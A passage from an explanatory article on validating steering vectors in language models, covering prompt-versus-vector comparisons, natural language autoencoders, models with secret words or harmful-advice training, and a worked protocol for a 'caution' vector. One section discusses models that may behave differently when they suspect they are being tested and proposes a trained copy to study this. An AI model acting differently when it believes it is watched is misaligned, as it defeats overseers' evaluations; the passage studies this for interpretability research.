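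Using published vectors for Llama 2 chat models, Gao and colleagues also found that the two kinds of test can give different results. The sycophancy vector made free-text replies more sycophantic but didn't raise the multiple-choice score, while the refusal vector raised its multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusals in free text. So the researcher should test the caution vector on the kind of advice users will receive, and have people check a sample of the judge's scores.

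She also needs to measure what else changes. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, steering hard towards relationship events reduced events in a character's mind by 16 percentage points and events in the outside world by 24. One event could count as all three kinds, so an increase in one did not force the others down. For the caution vector, the obvious things to measure are hedging, length, politeness, agreement with the user, and accuracy on facts and arithmetic.

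### How much of the prompt's effect the vector reproduces

A vector can pass all these checks and still do much less than the prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, Xu's vector had about 55% of the effect of asking for an analogy, according to the judge's overall scores. This share depends on who scores the explanations. Fifteen people rated a sample of explanations from three models for analogy, and their ratings averaged 1.32 without steering, 3.16 with the vector and 3.80 with the prompt. The vector therefore had 74% of the prompt's effect. The judge's analogy scores for the same models give only about 46%, mainly because the judge scored the ordinary technical explanations much higher than the people did.

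The average also doesn't show which answers change. If the cautious prompt mainly changes answers about medicines and the vector mainly changes answers about money, they could still have the same average. The researcher can measure the change that the prompt and the vector each cause on every question, then correlate the two sets of changes across questions. She should do the same for hedging and other side effects. If a vector reproduces only the prompt's effect on hedging, the correlation will be high for hedging and low for the advice.

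Even a high correlation doesn't show that the prompt works through the vector. For that she needs interchange interventions with the prompt in place.

### Reading a vector into words

These checks test only the rivals the researcher has thought of. Turning the vector into words might suggest others, such as the "dread" in the evil vector.

A natural language autoencoder does this with full descriptions instead of single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes its two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match:

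reward = −2(1 − cos)

Here cos is the cosine between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reward is 0 when the two match perfectly and −2 when they are at right angles.

This training doesn't require anyone to label what the activations mean, but before it begins, both parts learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The verbaliser may therefore guess what the text was about and describe that. For a caution vector, it might write "a user asking for financial advice", which describes the prompts rather than what they changed.

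*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this objection on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was "moon", "ship" or "snow", and none of the prompts contained it. The descriptions still named the right word at 14% to 27% of token positions, so they contained more than a summary of the prompt. As a related control, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asks the model for facts such as an essay writer's native language, using 32 phrasings for each fact, to check whether the descriptions reveal anything the model wouldn't say when asked.

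Different interpretation tools can also describe the same activation differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a natural language autoencoder with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Their outputs shared only a minority of concepts. So a description of the caution vector that doesn't mention hedging is poor evidence that the vector contains none.

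A steering vector is also an unusual input for these readers, because they are trained on whole activations and subtraction removes what all activations share. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the descriptions match the result of adding and subtracting word activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and very few named the subtracted word. So the descriptions can reflect a subtraction, at least for single words.

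A description can show that a concept is probably present in the vector, especially if descriptions of random and unrelated vectors don't mention it. It doesn't show how much of the vector is hedging and how much is caution, or which of them changes the advice. The token list for the "automated grader" vector predicted its effects no better than its prompts did, so the researcher should treat descriptions and token lists as suggestions for further steering tests.

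### Models with a known answer

Researchers can judge all these methods more easily by training a disposition into a model and checking whether each method recovers it, because they then know what the method should find.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used models with secret words, 20 trained from each of four original models. They gave a trained model and its original the same neutral prompt, subtracted one model's activation from the other's, and used an autoencoder to describe the difference in words. For most of the trained models, some descriptions included the secret word. The most informative token positions came before the user's message, so the method didn't require the model to generate any text.

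Testing on models whose secrets are known also exposes false successes. The autoencoder often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models with quite different secrets, so a test on only the "book" model would have overstated its accuracy. After further training on such differences, the autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B named the right word in 36% of descriptions for new models, up from 9%, and named most wrong words less than 2% of the time each.

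A secret word is much simpler than a disposition. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried three models trained on harmful material, one of which had learned to give risky financial advice. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what the training had changed, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens, one of the other methods, combines likely next words with samples of steered text. The baseline agent was given no activations but could send up to five prompts to both models.

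| Training data | Difference lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

All three methods beat the baseline on every model, but none did well on all of them. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of the text, such as a blog-style article with financial advice. The agent treated these recurring features as the main result and rarely noticed that the advice was harmful. This is the same mistake as confusing caution with the way a cautious adviser talks.

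These differences were between two models, not two prompts, so the results don't validate prompt vectors directly. They do show that a validation needs an independently known answer, a baseline that could also find it, and a count of wrong answers.

In Anthropic's steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, several vectors made the model talk less about being tested, with mixed effects on its behaviour. The model may have come to believe that the situations were real, or it may just have stopped mentioning its suspicions. Nobody knew how it would have behaved if it had believed they were real, so there was nothing to compare the steered behaviour with.

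A researcher can supply that target by training a copy of a model to behave differently, in some harmless way, whenever it has evidence that it is being tested. She then takes a vector from the original model and inhibits it in the copy. If the copy returns to its ordinary behaviour in tests, and inhibiting random vectors doesn't have the same effect, then inhibiting the vector does more than stop the model from talking about tests. The vector can't have picked up quirks of the added training, because it came from the original model. A model that learned to recognise tests during ordinary training might still represent them differently from the copy.

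### A protocol for the cautious adviser

The researcher begins with four kinds of system prompt, which ask for advice that is cautious and hedged, cautious and blunt, reckless and hedged, or reckless and blunt. She writes ten wordings of each, uses six to build vectors and saves the other four for testing. She also checks that the replies follow the instructions, since a "cautious and blunt" prompt is useless if the model hedges anyway.

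If CH, CB, RH and RB are the average activations under these prompts, the balanced caution vector and the hedging vector are

C = ½[(CH − RH) + (CB − RB)]

S = ½[(CH − CB) + (RH − RB)]

In the two-axis example, the averages would be (7, 1.75), (7, 0.25), (5, 1.75) and (5, 0.25), so C would be (2, 0) and S would be (0, 1.5). She tests both against v, the original vector from the plain cautious and reckless prompts.

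She chooses a layer and coefficients using questions about money only, matching the vectors by how much they change next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. Then she fixes everything and moves to the test questions:

- 200 questions with a risky and a careful option, about money, medicines and databases. The careful answer is "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half.
- 50 questions where the risk is trivial, such as whether to order an unfamiliar dish. An adviser who is cautious in a sensible way has no reason to object.
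- 100 questions about facts and arithmetic.

The main measure is how often the model recommends the riskier option. A judge who doesn't know the condition reads only the recommendation, without the surrounding prose, and people check a sample. A separate measure counts hedging phrases in the full reply.

| Check | Rival explanation | Result that would count against "caution" |
|---|---|---|
| Build the vector from new wordings and reverse the questions | Particular words, or a preference for "No" | The effect disappears or follows the word "No" |
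| Steer with S | Hedging | S changes the recommendations about as much as v |
| Shuffle the labels and report the cosines | The way she built the vector | Shuffled vectors with low cosines do as well |
| Steer with 99 random vectors | Any disturbance | Five or more do as well |
| Steer with vectors for politeness, pessimism and playing an adviser | Any real contrast between prompts | One of them does as well |
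| Subtract the vector | Any disturbance | The advice becomes more careful |
| Test on medicines and databases | Financial vocabulary | Only advice about money changes |
| Ask about trivial risks, facts and arithmetic | General negativity or damage | The model objects to the dish or makes more mistakes |
| Compare with the cautious prompt on each question | A different mechanism | The vector and the prompt change different questions |
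| Keep the cautious prompt but swap in the vector's reading from the reckless one | The prompt works by another route | The advice stays careful |
| Add the vector to a copy trained on blunt, risky advice | The vector changes only tone | The copy hedges more but recommends the same risks |

If the vector fails only the swap test, it can still be a good way to make the model cautious, but the researcher can't use it to explain how the prompt works. For the test in the last row, she takes the vector from the original model before training the copy.

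Suppose she runs the first comparisons on the 200 questions and gets these results:

| Condition | Riskier option recommended | Hedging phrases per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 2 |
| Cautious prompt | 10% | 5 |
| Original vector, v | 25% | 6 |
| Hedging vector, S | 30% | 6 |
| Balanced caution vector, C | 40% | 2 |
| 99 random vectors, average | 44% | 2 |
| 99 random vectors, range | 35% to 53% | 1 to 3 |

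The original vector outperforms every random vector, so its p-value is 0.01. It lowers risky recommendations by 25 percentage points, compared with 40 for the prompt. Many researchers would call it a caution vector on this evidence alone.

But the random vectors lower the rate by 6 points on average, 19 fewer than v. The hedging vector lowers it by 14 points more than the random average, even though the two sides of its contrast don't differ in caution. The balanced caution vector lowers it by only 4 points more than that average, well within the range of the random vectors. So v makes the advice more careful mostly by making the model hedge, and "caution" is the wrong name for it.

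If C had instead lowered the rate to 28% and S only to 43%, the results would be evidence of a caution direction that doesn't depend on hedging. She would then replace v with C and run the remaining checks on C.
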